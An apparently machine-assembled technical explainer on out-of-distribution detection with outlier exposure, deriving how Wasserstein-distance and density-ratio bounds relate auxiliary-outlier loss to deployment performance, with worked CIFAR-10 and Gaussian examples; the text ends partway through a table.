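# Distribution shift between auxiliary outliers and deployment data: how robust-risk bounds account for the mismatch

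## Detectors trained with auxiliary outliers

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside the range of data a machine-learning model learned to handle. An image classifier assigns probabilities to a fixed list of labels, so it labels even a picture of something not on the list, often with high confidence. A detector decides whether to accept the label or flag the input as unfamiliar so that a person or a more cautious procedure can deal with it. In automated diagnosis, for example, an unfamiliar input may show a disease that was absent from the training images.

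Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, also receives photographs of house numbers from SVHN (Street View House Numbers) when in use. The CIFAR-10 photographs are the in-distribution data, which the detector should accept. The house numbers belong to none of the ten classes, so they are the deployment outliers. The developer does not know their distribution, $D_O$, beforehand, but does have 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of web photographs of the same size. With the CIFAR-10 images removed, this collection can supply auxiliary outliers, whose distribution is $D_A$. The mismatch is the difference between $D_A$ and $D_O$.

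### The training objective

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be accurate on in-distribution data and unconfident on auxiliary outliers. Write $q_k(x)$ for the probability that the network gives to class $k$ on input $x$, $K$ for the number of classes and $w$ for the network's weights. Training minimises

$$R_I(w) + \alpha R_A(w),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the outliers count. Wang, Han and colleagues, in *W-DOE*, write out the two losses. On an in-distribution image with correct label $y$ the loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log q_y(x)$, and $R_I$ is its expected value. On an outlier the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform prediction, which gives every class probability $1/K$, to the network's prediction:

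$$\ell(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{q_k(x)} = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q_k(x).$$

$R_A$ is the expected value of this outlier loss over $D_A$. With ten classes, the loss is 0 when the model predicts 0.10 for every class. It rises to 0.45 when the model predicts 0.55 for one class and 0.05 for each of the others, and to 1.85 when it predicts 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others (author's own arithmetic, natural logarithms). The developer has only finite samples, so training minimises averages over those samples instead of the expected values.

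The third risk, $R_O$, is the expected value of the same outlier loss over the deployment outliers, and it is the one that matters after release. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) treats $R_I + \alpha R_O$ as the quantity to minimise. Training cannot minimise it directly because developers have no sample from $D_O$.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

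A trained network becomes a detector once it has a score and a threshold. The softmax function turns the network's raw outputs into $K$ class probabilities, and the simplest score, the maximum softmax score, is the largest of these. The detector accepts inputs whose scores reach the threshold and flags the rest. The missed-outlier rate is the share of outliers that it accepts.

Here are ten invented inputs, five of each kind, with their scores (author's own example).

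| Kind of input | Scores |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.62 |
| Outlier | 0.95, 0.70, 0.45, 0.31, 0.18 |

FPR95 is the missed-outlier rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution data. With only five in-distribution inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold drops to 0.62, the lowest of their scores. Two of the five outliers score above that, so FPR95 is 40%. Rejecting the input at 0.62 would allow a threshold of 0.88 and reduce the missed-outlier rate to 20%. A few hard in-distribution images can therefore raise FPR95 substantially.

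AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores above a random outlier. In the example, the in-distribution inputs at 0.99 and 0.97 score above all five outliers, those at 0.93 and 0.88 score above four each, and the one at 0.62 scores above three. The in-distribution input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%.

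The developer can set the threshold from in-distribution data alone, but the resulting missed-outlier rate depends on $D_O$, and the developer can't measure it until outliers appear in deployment. Wang and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the outliers. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary classifier also accepts 48.89% of the house numbers (its FPR95). Outlier exposure with Tiny Images lowers FPR95 to 2.36% and raises AUROC from 91.97% to 99.27%.

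### The original experiments

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) gave the method its name and standard form in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned a trained network for ten passes over the training data, with Tiny Images as the auxiliary outliers and a weight of 0.5 on the outlier term. Their outlier loss was the cross-entropy to the uniform prediction, which exceeds the KL divergence by the constant $\log K$ and so has the same minimiser. They tested on eight collections not used in training: three kinds of synthetic image (Gaussian noise, random two-valued pixels and computer-drawn blobs), photographs of textures, house numbers, two collections of scenes, and CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes do not overlap with the ten of CIFAR-10.

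Averaged over the eight collections and ten runs, FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. This FPR95 reverses the definition above. It is the share of in-distribution images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the outliers. In the ten-input example, the reversed measure gives 60% instead of 40%, so these FPR95 figures are not directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

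Hendrycks and colleagues argued that a network learns heuristics from the auxiliary outliers and that "these heuristics generalize to unseen distributions", even when the auxiliary and test outliers are not close to each other. Their best evidence is a house-number classifier that became better at flagging emojis after exposure to natural photographs. Their claim is a good deal more credible because they set the weight on the outlier term using separate validation outliers, instead of tuning to each test collection as some earlier work had done.

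Training on auxiliary outliers improves the detection of unseen outliers unevenly. Exposing a classifier of 365 kinds of scene to a large set of ImageNet photographs did not improve its FPR95 on 69 further kinds of scene (87.3% before, 87.5% after). Training on outliers made by adding Gaussian noise to in-distribution images did not help the network detect other outliers. The word "unseen" is also ambiguous. The test images were new to the network, but a broad scrape of the web probably contains many pictures of textures, rooms and streets, so the auxiliary and test sets may have rather similar distributions even if they share no images.

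### What outlier exposure learns with unlimited data

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) showed in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that, with unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, the objective leads to a ratio of two densities combined with the classifier's ordinary confidence.

Fix an image $x$. Let $p_I(x)$ and $p_A(x)$ be the densities of in-distribution data and auxiliary outliers at $x$, and let $c_k(x)$ be the true probability of class $k$ if $x$ is an in-distribution image. The part of the objective that depends on the prediction at $x$ is

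$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[p_I(x)\,c_k(x) + \alpha\, p_A(x)\,\frac{1}{K}\right]\log q_k(x).$$

This is a cross-entropy with the square brackets as weights, and a cross-entropy is smallest when the prediction is proportional to its weights. The weights add up to $p_I(x) + \alpha p_A(x)$. Dividing by that sum gives the optimal prediction,

$$q_k^*(x) = g(x)\,c_k(x) + \bigl(1-g(x)\bigr)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad g(x) = \frac{p_I(x)}{p_I(x)+\alpha\, p_A(x)}.$$

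Bitterwolf and colleagues prove the same formula with Lagrange multipliers; the shorter proof is the author's own. The factor $g(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is in-distribution, in a stream that contains $\alpha$ auxiliary outliers for every in-distribution image. It equals $r/(r+\alpha)$, where $r = p_I/p_A$ is the ratio of the two densities, so it depends on the densities only through $r$ and increases with $r$. Scoring inputs by $g$ therefore ranks them exactly as scoring by $r$ does, with the same FPR95 and AUROC. This ranking would be optimal on both metrics if the deployment outliers also came from $D_A$.

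The maximum softmax score is not quite $g$. Taking the largest class probability in the formula gives

$$s^*(x) = \frac{1}{K} + g(x)\left[\max_k c_k(x) - \frac{1}{K}\right].$$

An input scores high only if it looks more like in-distribution data than like an auxiliary outlier and also clearly belongs to one class. With ten classes and $g = 0.9$, an image that is clearly a truck scores 0.91, while one that could equally well be a truck or a car scores 0.46 (author's own arithmetic). As the weight $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, $g$ approaches 1 and the ranking depends only on class confidence; for very large $\alpha$, the ranking follows the density ratio multiplied by the term in square brackets (author's own derivation).

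The mixture has a drawback, which Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate with coins. Suppose a classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin, and the auxiliary outliers are poker chips. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best prediction for a photograph of that side is uniform, as it is for a poker chip. The maximum softmax score therefore cannot separate the two, although they look clearly different and a detector based on $g$ alone could easily tell them apart.

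These statements describe an ideal limit. The paper concedes that real training may approach it extremely slowly and that a network has biases of its own. It tests whether the formula describes real networks by training one with eleven outputs, ten for the classes and one to tell CIFAR-10 from the auxiliary outliers, and combining the outputs as in $s^*$. This network's FPR95 averaged 16.06% over seven collections of unseen outliers, compared with 15.20% for ordinary outlier exposure with the same auxiliary set. The theorem would lead us to expect similar averages, but they do not prove that the two detectors make the same mistakes.

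### How the auxiliary set shapes the detector

The formula for $g$ depends on $p_A$ but not on $p_O$, the density of the deployment outliers. More data bring the network closer to $g$ but do not change $g$ itself. Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and that a house-number photograph has $p_I(x) = 1$ in some unit and would belong to a particular class with probability 0.8 if it were a CIFAR-10 image. If the auxiliary set contains many similar pictures, say $p_A(x) = 4$, then $g = 0.2$ and the score is 0.24. If it contains few, say $p_A(x) = 0.05$, then $g = 0.95$ and the score is 0.77 (author's own example). The first detector would probably flag the photograph, and the second might well accept it. Where $p_I$ and $p_A$ are both zero, the objective does not constrain the prediction, and the score depends on how the network extrapolates.

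Experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues show how large the effect can be. The table gives the FPR95, in per cent, of CIFAR-10 detectors for four kinds of outlier. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, and OpenImages is a large, varied collection of photographs.

| Auxiliary outliers in training | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.33 | 62.91 | 83.79 | 75.69 |
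| SVHN | 0.03 | 60.55 | 76.51 | 92.01 |
| OpenImages | 9.58 | 54.05 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 1.96 | 26.12 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

The networks in these rows were not trained identically (the OpenImages network had extra data augmentation, for instance), but the differences in their results are far too big for that to matter much. The detector trained on house numbers detects almost all of them but still accepts three quarters of the portraits. It does worse on uniform noise than a network with no outlier training. Its FPR95 averaged 63.73% across the seven collections it had not seen, compared with 66.36% for the ordinary classifier on the same seven (the second average is the author's own calculation).

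Tiny Images has an advantage on CIFAR-100 because it resembles that dataset more closely than OpenImages does. The creators of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 took their pictures from Tiny Images. The creators of Tiny Images withdrew it after other researchers pointed out offensive pictures in it, so Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages for their main experiments.

They also describe a failure that training curves would not reveal. If the in-distribution images and the auxiliary outliers are shrunk with different resizing methods, the network can learn to recognise the traces of the resizing. The loss on auxiliary outliers then drops almost to zero, but detection of other outliers does not improve.

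So $R_A$ can be low while $R_O$ is high, because an average can hide large losses on rare inputs. Suppose that 99% of auxiliary outliers have a loss of 0.01 and the remaining 1%, all of one unusual kind, have a loss of 2. Then $R_A$ is about 0.03, but if the deployment outliers are all of that unusual kind, $R_O$ is 2 (author's own example). Wang and colleagues note that the standard set-up lets the two distributions differ arbitrarily. That assumption alone does not rule out this example. A guarantee about $R_O$ also needs a limit on how sharply the outlier loss can change from one input to another, and a measure of how far apart $D_A$ and $D_O$ are, such as the Wasserstein distance.

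## How the guarantee weakens as the outlier distributions move apart

### The Wasserstein-1 distance

Picture each distribution as a pile of sand, with more sand where inputs are more common. A transport plan for turning one pile into the other lists how much sand to move from each place to each other place. Its cost is the amount of sand times the distance it travels, added up over all the moves. The Wasserstein-1 distance, $W$, is the cost of the cheapest plan:

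$$W(D_O, D_A) = \inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over the couplings of the two distributions, which are the ways of pairing a random deployment outlier $x$ with a random auxiliary outlier $x'$ without changing the distribution of either. In *W-DOE*, Wang and colleagues take $\lVert x - x'\rVert$ to be the Euclidean distance between the two inputs.

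Suppose that outliers can take only three values, 0, 1 and 3 on a line (author's own example).

| Position | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of auxiliary outliers | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of deployment outliers | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The auxiliary distribution has 0.3 too much mass at position 0 and 0.1 too much at position 1, and both surpluses have to move to position 3. The total mass times distance is $0.3 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.1$. Pairing the outliers at random is also a valid plan, but its total is 1.62. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives a shortcut for distributions on a line, where $W$ is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. The curves here differ by 0.3 between positions 0 and 1 and by 0.4 between positions 1 and 3, so the area is again $0.3 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.1$.

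### How steeply the loss can change

The Lipschitz constant $L$ measures how sharply the outlier loss can change. It is the smallest number that satisfies

$$|\ell(x) - \ell(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. If the loss is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 at the three positions above, the steepest stretch is the first one, where the loss rises by 0.3 over a distance of 1, so $L = 0.3$.

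For a neural network, $L$ depends mostly on how much the network can stretch distances. If $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are its raw outputs before the softmax, the outlier loss is $\log\sum_k e^{z_k} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k - \log K$, and its derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $q_k - 1/K$. The vector of these derivatives has length at most $\sqrt{1 - 1/K}$, which is below 1, so the loss never changes faster than the raw outputs do (author's own derivation). But the raw outputs can change very fast, since ten layers that can each double a distance could together stretch it by a factor of 1,024. Multiplying the layers' factors gives an upper limit on $L$, and the true value may be far lower.

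The unit of distance doesn't affect the bound, which contains $W$ and $L$ only as a product. Storing pixel values as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies $W$ by 255 and divides $L$ by 255, so the product stays the same.

### From distance to expected loss

Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality connects the two quantities. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. In the form given in the textbook *Functional Analysis* (2021), the theorem is

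$$W(D_O, D_A) = \max_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}} \Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_O} f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_A} f(x')\Bigr\}.$$

The bound on $R_O$ needs only the easy half of this, which is that no 1-Lipschitz function can exceed $W$. For any coupling $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_O} f - \mathbb{E}_{D_A} f = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,[f(x) - f(x')] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert,$$

and choosing the cheapest coupling makes the right-hand side $W$. Dividing the outlier loss by $L$ gives a 1-Lipschitz function, so $(R_O - R_A)/L$ is at most $W$. Therefore

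$$R_O \le R_A + L\,W(D_O, D_A).$$

In the three-point example, $R_A = 0.35$ and $R_O = 0.64$, while the bound is $0.35 + 0.3 \times 1.1 = 0.68$. The transport plan is optimal by duality. The function $f(x) = x$ is 1-Lipschitz and averages 2.0 over the deployment outliers and 0.9 over the auxiliary ones. The difference, 1.1, is a lower bound on $W$ and equals the average distance the plan moves mass.

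The same argument with the two distributions swapped gives $R_A \le R_O + LW$. The proof in *W-DOE* uses this inequality at a step that needs $R_O \le R_A + LW$. The error does not affect the result, because duality gives both inequalities.

The bound is sometimes exact. In the earlier example, 99% of auxiliary outliers have a loss of 0.01, 1% have a loss of 2, and all deployment outliers are of the rare kind. If each kind sits at a single point and the two points are a distance $d$ apart, 99% of the mass has to travel $d$, so $W = 0.99d$. The loss changes by 1.99 over that distance, so $L = 1.99/d$. The bound is then $0.03 + 1.97 = 2.00$, which equals $R_O$ (author's own calculation). So no smaller bound that uses only $R_A$, $L$ and $W$ can hold in general.

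### The bound for ordinary outlier exposure

The inequality above applies to any fixed network. Training adds one more source of error, the gap between sample averages and expected losses. Write $J(w) = R_I(w) + \alpha R_A(w)$ for the expected objective, $\hat{J}(w)$ for its average over the training samples, $\hat{w}$ for the weights that minimise $\hat{J}$, and $w^*$ for the weights that minimise $J$. If $\hat{J}$ and $J$ differ by at most $\eta$ for every choice of weights, then

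$$J(\hat{w}) \le \hat{J}(\hat{w}) + \eta \le \hat{J}(w^*) + \eta \le J(w^*) + 2\eta.$$

The middle step holds because no weights have a lower training average than $\hat{w}$. Replacing $R_A(\hat{w})$ by $R_O(\hat{w})$ costs at most $\alpha L W$, so

$$R_I(\hat{w}) + \alpha R_O(\hat{w}) \le \min_w \bigl[R_I(w) + \alpha R_A(w)\bigr] + \alpha L\,W(D_O, D_A) + 2\eta.$$

Wang and colleagues give this guarantee for outlier exposure in *Learning to Augment Distributions*. The first term on the right is the best value of the training objective any weights could reach with unlimited data. It is large if the network is too small for the task, or if auxiliary outliers and in-distribution data overlap. The second term is the amount the mismatch adds to the bound. The third is the sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $n$ in-distribution images and $m$ auxiliary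 outliers.

*W-DOE* spells out the sampling error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, Wang and colleagues put it at no more than

$$(1+\alpha)\,\frac{2\epsilon}{\sqrt{\min\{m,n\}}}, \qquad \epsilon = 2CL + A\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}},$$

where $A$ is the largest possible loss and $C$ comes from the Rademacher complexity of the networks, a measure of how well they can fit random noise. With 50,000 samples of each kind, $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the part that contains $A$ comes to about $0.02A$ (author's own arithmetic). The part that contains $C$ is probably much larger for a deep network, and the paper does not estimate it. Four times as much data would halve the whole sampling term, but the mismatch term would stay exactly where it was. A developer who doubles the size of a web scrape from the same source buys nothing there.

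In the theorem, *W-DOE* uses a single Lipschitz constant $L$ for both the sampling term and the mismatch term, and justifies it by arguing that the loss is Lipschitz in the weights $w$. But the mismatch term requires the loss to be Lipschitz in the input $x$, which is a different property with a different constant. *Learning to Augment Distributions* uses separate constants. The theorem still holds because a network with bounded weights and standard activation functions has both properties, but a small constant for the weights is not evidence of a small constant for the inputs.

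### A one-dimensional example

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of mismatch with a simulation in which each input is a single number. In-distribution data follow a normal distribution with mean −2.5, and deployment outliers follow one with mean 0.5. The auxiliary outliers have mean 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. Each distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, and samples come only from within three standard deviations of the mean, so that a boundary can separate the training data perfectly.

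For two normal distributions with equal spread, $W$ is the difference between the means. Sliding one onto the other moves every point by exactly that distance, and the function $f(x) = x$ shows that no other way of matching them has a smaller average distance. The three mismatches are therefore 1, 2 and 3.

The detector flags everything above a boundary halfway between the in-distribution mean and the auxiliary mean. With an auxiliary mean of 1.5, the boundary is at −0.5, two standard deviations below the mean of the deployment outliers, so the detector misses about 2% of them. With an auxiliary mean of 2.5, the boundary is at 0, one standard deviation below their mean, and the detector misses about 16%. With an auxiliary mean of 3.5, the boundary is at their mean, and the detector misses half. The rates in the table account for the cut-off tails, and the table also covers all the other boundaries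 that would have fitted the training data (rates and ranges are the author's own calculation).

| Auxiliary mean | Mismatch $W$ | Midpoint boundary | Missed-outlier rate | Boundaries with no training errors | Missed-outlier rates they allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 2.1% | −1 to 0 | 0% to 15.8% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 15.8% | −1 to 1 | 0% to 84.2% |
| 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 50.0% | −1 to 2 | 0% to 100% |

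I think the last two columns matter more than the midpoint rates, because the training data for any detector trained this way leave a gap, and something other than the data must determine where in that gap the boundary falls. The midpoint is a reasonable choice, and would be the best one for complete normal distributions. With the tails removed, though, every boundary in the gap has zero training error. When the mismatch is 3, one of these boundaries catches every deployment outlier and another misses them all. The training data also leave a neural network's boundary undetermined, but in thousands of dimensions, and the network's architecture and training procedure determine which boundary it learns. Training against the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball makes this choice deliberate, and in this example it moves the boundary towards the in-distribution data.

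### A ceiling and not a prediction

Wang and colleagues' theorem shows that the upper limit on the loss rises linearly with the Wasserstein distance. They conclude that detection performance on unseen data "degrades linearly" with that distance, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. In their simulation, the missed-outlier rate goes from 2% to 16% to 50%, which isn't a straight line. They draw linear bounds over the simulated error rates, but those bounds don't follow from the theorem, because the simulation counts errors with a loss that jumps from 1 to 0 at the boundary and so has no finite Lipschitz constant.

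A ramp can stand in for the jump (author's own derivation). Let the loss be 1 for every missed outlier and fall in a straight line to 0 at a distance $s$ above the boundary. The ramp is never below the error count, and its Lipschitz constant is $1/s$, so

$$\text{missed-outlier rate} \le (\text{average ramp loss on auxiliary outliers}) + \frac{W}{s}.$$

A wider ramp lowers the second term but penalises more auxiliary outliers. For a mismatch of 1, a width of 2 is close to the best choice and gives a ceiling of $0.10 + 0.50$, or 60%. For a mismatch of 2, a width of 3 gives $0.18 + 0.67$, or 85%. For a mismatch of 3, no width gives a ceiling below 100%. The true rates for these mismatches are 2%, 16% and 50%, so the ceiling is far too high even in one dimension with every distribution known.

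Mismatch can also reduce the loss. If the losses at positions 0, 1 and 3 in the three-point example are instead 0.9, 0.6 and 0, $L$ is still 0.3 and $W$ is still 1.1, but $R_A$ is 0.63 and $R_O$ is only 0.30, compared with a bound of 0.96. $R_O$ is lower than $R_A$ because the deployment outliers have moved toward the position where the detector's loss is lowest.

This makes the bound hard to test against experiments. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), outlier exposure improves detection on most benchmarks of unfamiliar classes but not on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, probably because the digits look so unlike natural photographs. The bound is consistent with this result, but also with the opposite one, in which Hendrycks and colleagues used natural photographs to improve the detection of emojis.

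Some bounds on generalisation, where a model must stay accurate when its test data change, have a related weakness. They measure the shift by how well a family of classifiers can tell training data from test data. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) points out that this measure can reach its maximum when a single pixel flips between training and test, which makes the bound uninformative even though the task is hardly any harder. The Wasserstein distance works better in that case. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one value in each image moves the distribution by at most 1, whereas two 32-by-32 colour images can be up to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ apart (author's own arithmetic).

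### From loss to missed outliers

$R_O$ is an average loss, but a user wants to know how many outliers go undetected. Markov's inequality turns the average into a bound on that number. If every missed outlier has at least some minimum loss, a low average means that few are missed. The calculation below is the author's own.

Take ten classes and a detector that accepts an input when its largest class probability is at least 0.9. Suppose that an outlier gets through with largest probability $p$. The other nine classes share $1-p$, and the outlier loss is smallest when they share it equally, because the logarithm is concave. Hence

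$$\ell(x) \ge -\log 10 - \frac{1}{10}\left[\log p + 9\log\frac{1-p}{9}\right].$$

The right-hand side increases with $p$ for every $p$ above 0.1, so its lowest value for an accepted outlier is at $p = 0.9$:

$$-2.303 - \frac{1}{10}\bigl[-0.105 + 9 \times (-4.500)\bigr] = -2.303 + 4.060 \approx 1.76.$$

The unit is the nat, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Outliers that the detector flags cost at least 0, so $R_O$ is at least 1.76 times the missed-outlier rate, and

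$$\text{missed-outlier rate} \le \frac{R_O}{1.76} \le \frac{R_A + L\,W(D_O, D_A)}{1.76}.$$

If $R_O$ is 0.35, the detector misses at most 20% of outliers. To guarantee that it misses at most 5%, a developer needs $R_O$ to be at most 0.088.

The divisor depends on the threshold. The minimum loss from each missed outlier is only 0.79 at a threshold of 0.7 and 0.37 at 0.5, so the same $R_O$ gives a much weaker guarantee. Raising the threshold strengthens the guarantee but flags more in-distribution data, and a developer who fixes the false-alarm rate first must accept the resulting threshold.

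Markov's inequality can be very loose. Suppose every deployment outlier has a largest class probability of 0.89, with the remainder split equally among the other classes. The detector flags all of them, but $R_O$ is 1.67, so the conversion only bounds the missed-outlier rate at 95%.

### When the bound is empty

A bound on $R_O$ carries no information once it exceeds the largest possible loss. The KL loss grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero, so Wang and colleagues assume a bounded loss, on the grounds that inputs and weights are bounded. If a ten-class network never assigns any class a probability below one in a million, its loss cannot exceed 10.13, and the bound carries no information when $R_A + LW$ is above that. The bound on the missed-outlier rate stops being informative at a much lower value of $R_A + LW$, 1.76 for a threshold of 0.9.

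How soon this happens depends on $L$, and a good detector cannot have a very small $L$ (author's own argument). An in-distribution image that the network classifies with probability 0.99 would have an outlier loss of at least 3.82, while an auxiliary outlier with a uniform prediction has a loss of 0. If the two images are a distance $d$ apart, $L$ is at least $3.82/d$. So $LW$ reaches 1.76 once $W$ reaches $0.46d$, and the guarantee is empty unless the mismatch is less than about half the distance between the closest such pair. For a pair 10 units apart, $L$ is at least 0.38. With $R_A = 0.03$, guaranteeing a missed-outlier rate of at most 5% would then require a mismatch of no more than 0.15, on a scale where changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 counts as 1.

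The proof compares the loss only between deployment outliers and the auxiliary outliers paired with them, so how steep the loss is elsewhere doesn't matter. A smaller constant would be enough if the deployment outliers were certain to stay well away from the in-distribution data. But the developer doesn't know where they will be, and the most worrying outliers are those that resemble in-distribution data.

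Without a sample from $D_O$, a developer also cannot compute $W(D_O, D_A)$ before deployment. The developer can compute the distance from the auxiliary outliers to some test collection, but the result describes only that collection. The computation is also laborious because, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* notes, the dual formula still has a constraint for every pair of points. With 50,000 images in each set, there are 2.5 billion pairs. For unknown outliers, the developer can offer only a conditional guarantee, such as "if the mismatch is at most 2, then $R_O$ is at most $R_A + 2L$", and the condition remains an assumption about unseen data.

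## When distance is a poor guide to how well detection transfers

### Density ratios

The Wasserstein bound adds $LW$ to $R_A$. A good detector cannot have a very small $L$, so the bound can stay high even when training brings $R_A$ close to zero. A bound based on densities multiplies $R_A$ instead. Suppose that deployment outliers are nowhere more than $B$ times as dense as auxiliary outliers, so that $p_O(x) \le B\,p_A(x)$ for every input $x$. The outlier loss is never negative, so

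$$R_O = \int \ell(x)\,p_O(x)\,dx \le B\int \ell(x)\,p_A(x)\,dx = B\,R_A.$$

This bound needs no Lipschitz constant, and halving $R_A$ halves it. The argument also works if the loss is 1 for every missed outlier and 0 for every flagged one. The average loss is then the missed-outlier rate, so that rate in deployment is at most $B$ times the rate on auxiliary outliers. The derivations and arithmetic on density ratios are the author's own.

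In the earlier example with outliers at positions 0, 1 and 3, the density ratios are 0.4, 0.67 and 3, so $B = 3$. The bound is $3 \times 0.35 = 1.05$, which is worse than the Wasserstein bound of 0.68. But if training reduced $R_A$ to 0.001, the density bound would be 0.003 no matter how steep the loss was.

The density ratio between $D_O$ and $D_A$ has no finite bound $B$ if deployment outliers occur where auxiliary outliers never do. For example, if $D_A$ is a finite collection of photographs and $D_O$ is the same collection with one colour value in each photograph changed by 0.001, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.001, but the new images have probability zero under $D_A$. Even where a finite $B$ exists, it can be enormous for images. If the 3,072 colour values in a small photograph are independent and the density ratio reaches 1.01 for each, the ratio for whole images reaches $1.01^{3072}$,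 or about 19 trillion.

The bound survives if the exceptions are rare. When a fraction $\varepsilon$ of deployment outliers lies where the ratio exceeds $B$, counting all of them as missed gives

$$\text{missed-outlier rate in deployment} \le B \times (\text{missed-outlier rate on auxiliary outliers}) + \varepsilon.$$

With the tails restored, the one-dimensional Gaussian example with an auxiliary mean of 1.5 and a boundary at −0.5 has a density ratio of $e^{4-4x}$. This ratio grows without limit as $x$ falls, but it exceeds 500 only for the lowest 1.8% of deployment outliers. The detector misses about 3 in 100,000 auxiliary outliers. Multiplying that rate by 500 gives 1.6%, and adding the 1.8% gives a bound of 3.3% before rounding the two parts. The true rate is 2.3%, and the Wasserstein ceiling was 60%. To use the density-ratio bound, though, a developer would have to know both densities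 and confirm a missed-outlier rate of 3 in 100,000.

### Setting the threshold by false alarms

Both bounds apply to a detector with a fixed boundary. FPR95 instead fixes the false-alarm rate, the share of in-distribution data wrongly flagged, at 5%. Neyman–Pearson detection also limits this rate and aims to miss as few outliers as possible within that limit.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best detector for outliers with a known density $p(x)$. It flags $x$ when $p(x)/p_I(x)$ is at least a threshold $\lambda$, chosen so that the false-alarm rate equals the limit. Suppose a second detector stays within the same limit. The region that only the second detector flags contains no more in-distribution data than the region that only the first flags. It also has fewer than $\lambda$ outliers per unit of in-distribution data, while the first detector's region has at least $\lambda$. The second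 detector therefore cannot catch more outliers.

With unlimited data, outlier exposure ranks inputs by the ratio of $p_I$ to $p_A$, apart from the effect of class confidence. With a threshold set on in-distribution data, it therefore comes close to the Neyman–Pearson detector for the auxiliary outliers. Its performance on deployment outliers depends on whether the same ranking is best for detecting both kinds of outlier, which can be true even when the two outlier distributions are far apart.

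In the Gaussian example, all the distributions have the same spread, and with complete tails the ratio $p_A/p_I$ rises steadily with $x$ for each of the three auxiliary means. A threshold on the ratio is therefore a threshold on $x$. A false-alarm rate of 5% sets this threshold at $-2.5 + 1.645 \times 0.5 = -1.68$, whether the auxiliary mean is 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, so the missed-outlier rate no longer depends on the mismatch. The detector misses about 7 deployment outliers in a million, whereas the midpoint boundaries missed 2%, 16% and 50% (author's own calculation). Some of this improvement comes from allowing more false alarms, since the midpoint boundary at −0.5 flags only about 3 in-distribution inputs in 100,000.

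Kalan and Kpotufe (2023), in *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning*, likewise use Gaussians to show how outlier detection differs from ordinary classification, where the best boundary would move with the outliers. They prove that a detector optimal for auxiliary outliers is also optimal for deployment outliers if some threshold on $p_O/p_I$ flags the same region. Their counterexample has two outlier distributions with the same mean but different spreads.

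Even then, the wrong rule may work just as well. Suppose the auxiliary outliers have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the deployment outliers have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.25. The best rule for the deployment outliers flags inputs between −1.68 and 4.68, and the best rule for the auxiliary outliers flags everything above −1.68. Both catch practically every deployment outlier (author's own example).

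The result also needs an assumption about regions that contain deployment outliers but no auxiliary ones. Two detectors can do equally well on auxiliary outliers even if one flags such a region and the other accepts it. Kalan and Kpotufe handle this by considering only detectors that flag everything outside the range of in-distribution data. A neural network trained by outlier exposure isn't guaranteed to do this.

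### The same distance in different directions

In two dimensions, direction matters as well as distance. Suppose in-distribution data follow a standard normal distribution centred at (0, 0), and the auxiliary outliers have the same spread around (4, 0). The density ratio depends only on the first coordinate, so the best detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags inputs whose first coordinate exceeds 1.645.

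The table shows how this detector does on four sets of deployment outliers. Each set has the same spread as the auxiliary outliers and lies at a Wasserstein distance of 5.66 from them. The last column gives the missed-outlier rate of the best detector for each set, also at a 5% false-alarm rate (author's own example).

| Centre of deployment outliers | Distance from in-distribution centre | Missed by the auxiliary-trained detector | Missed by the best detector |
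|---|---|---|---|
| (9.66, 0) | 9.66 | almost none | almost none |
| (4, 5.66) | 6.93 | 0.9% | almost none |
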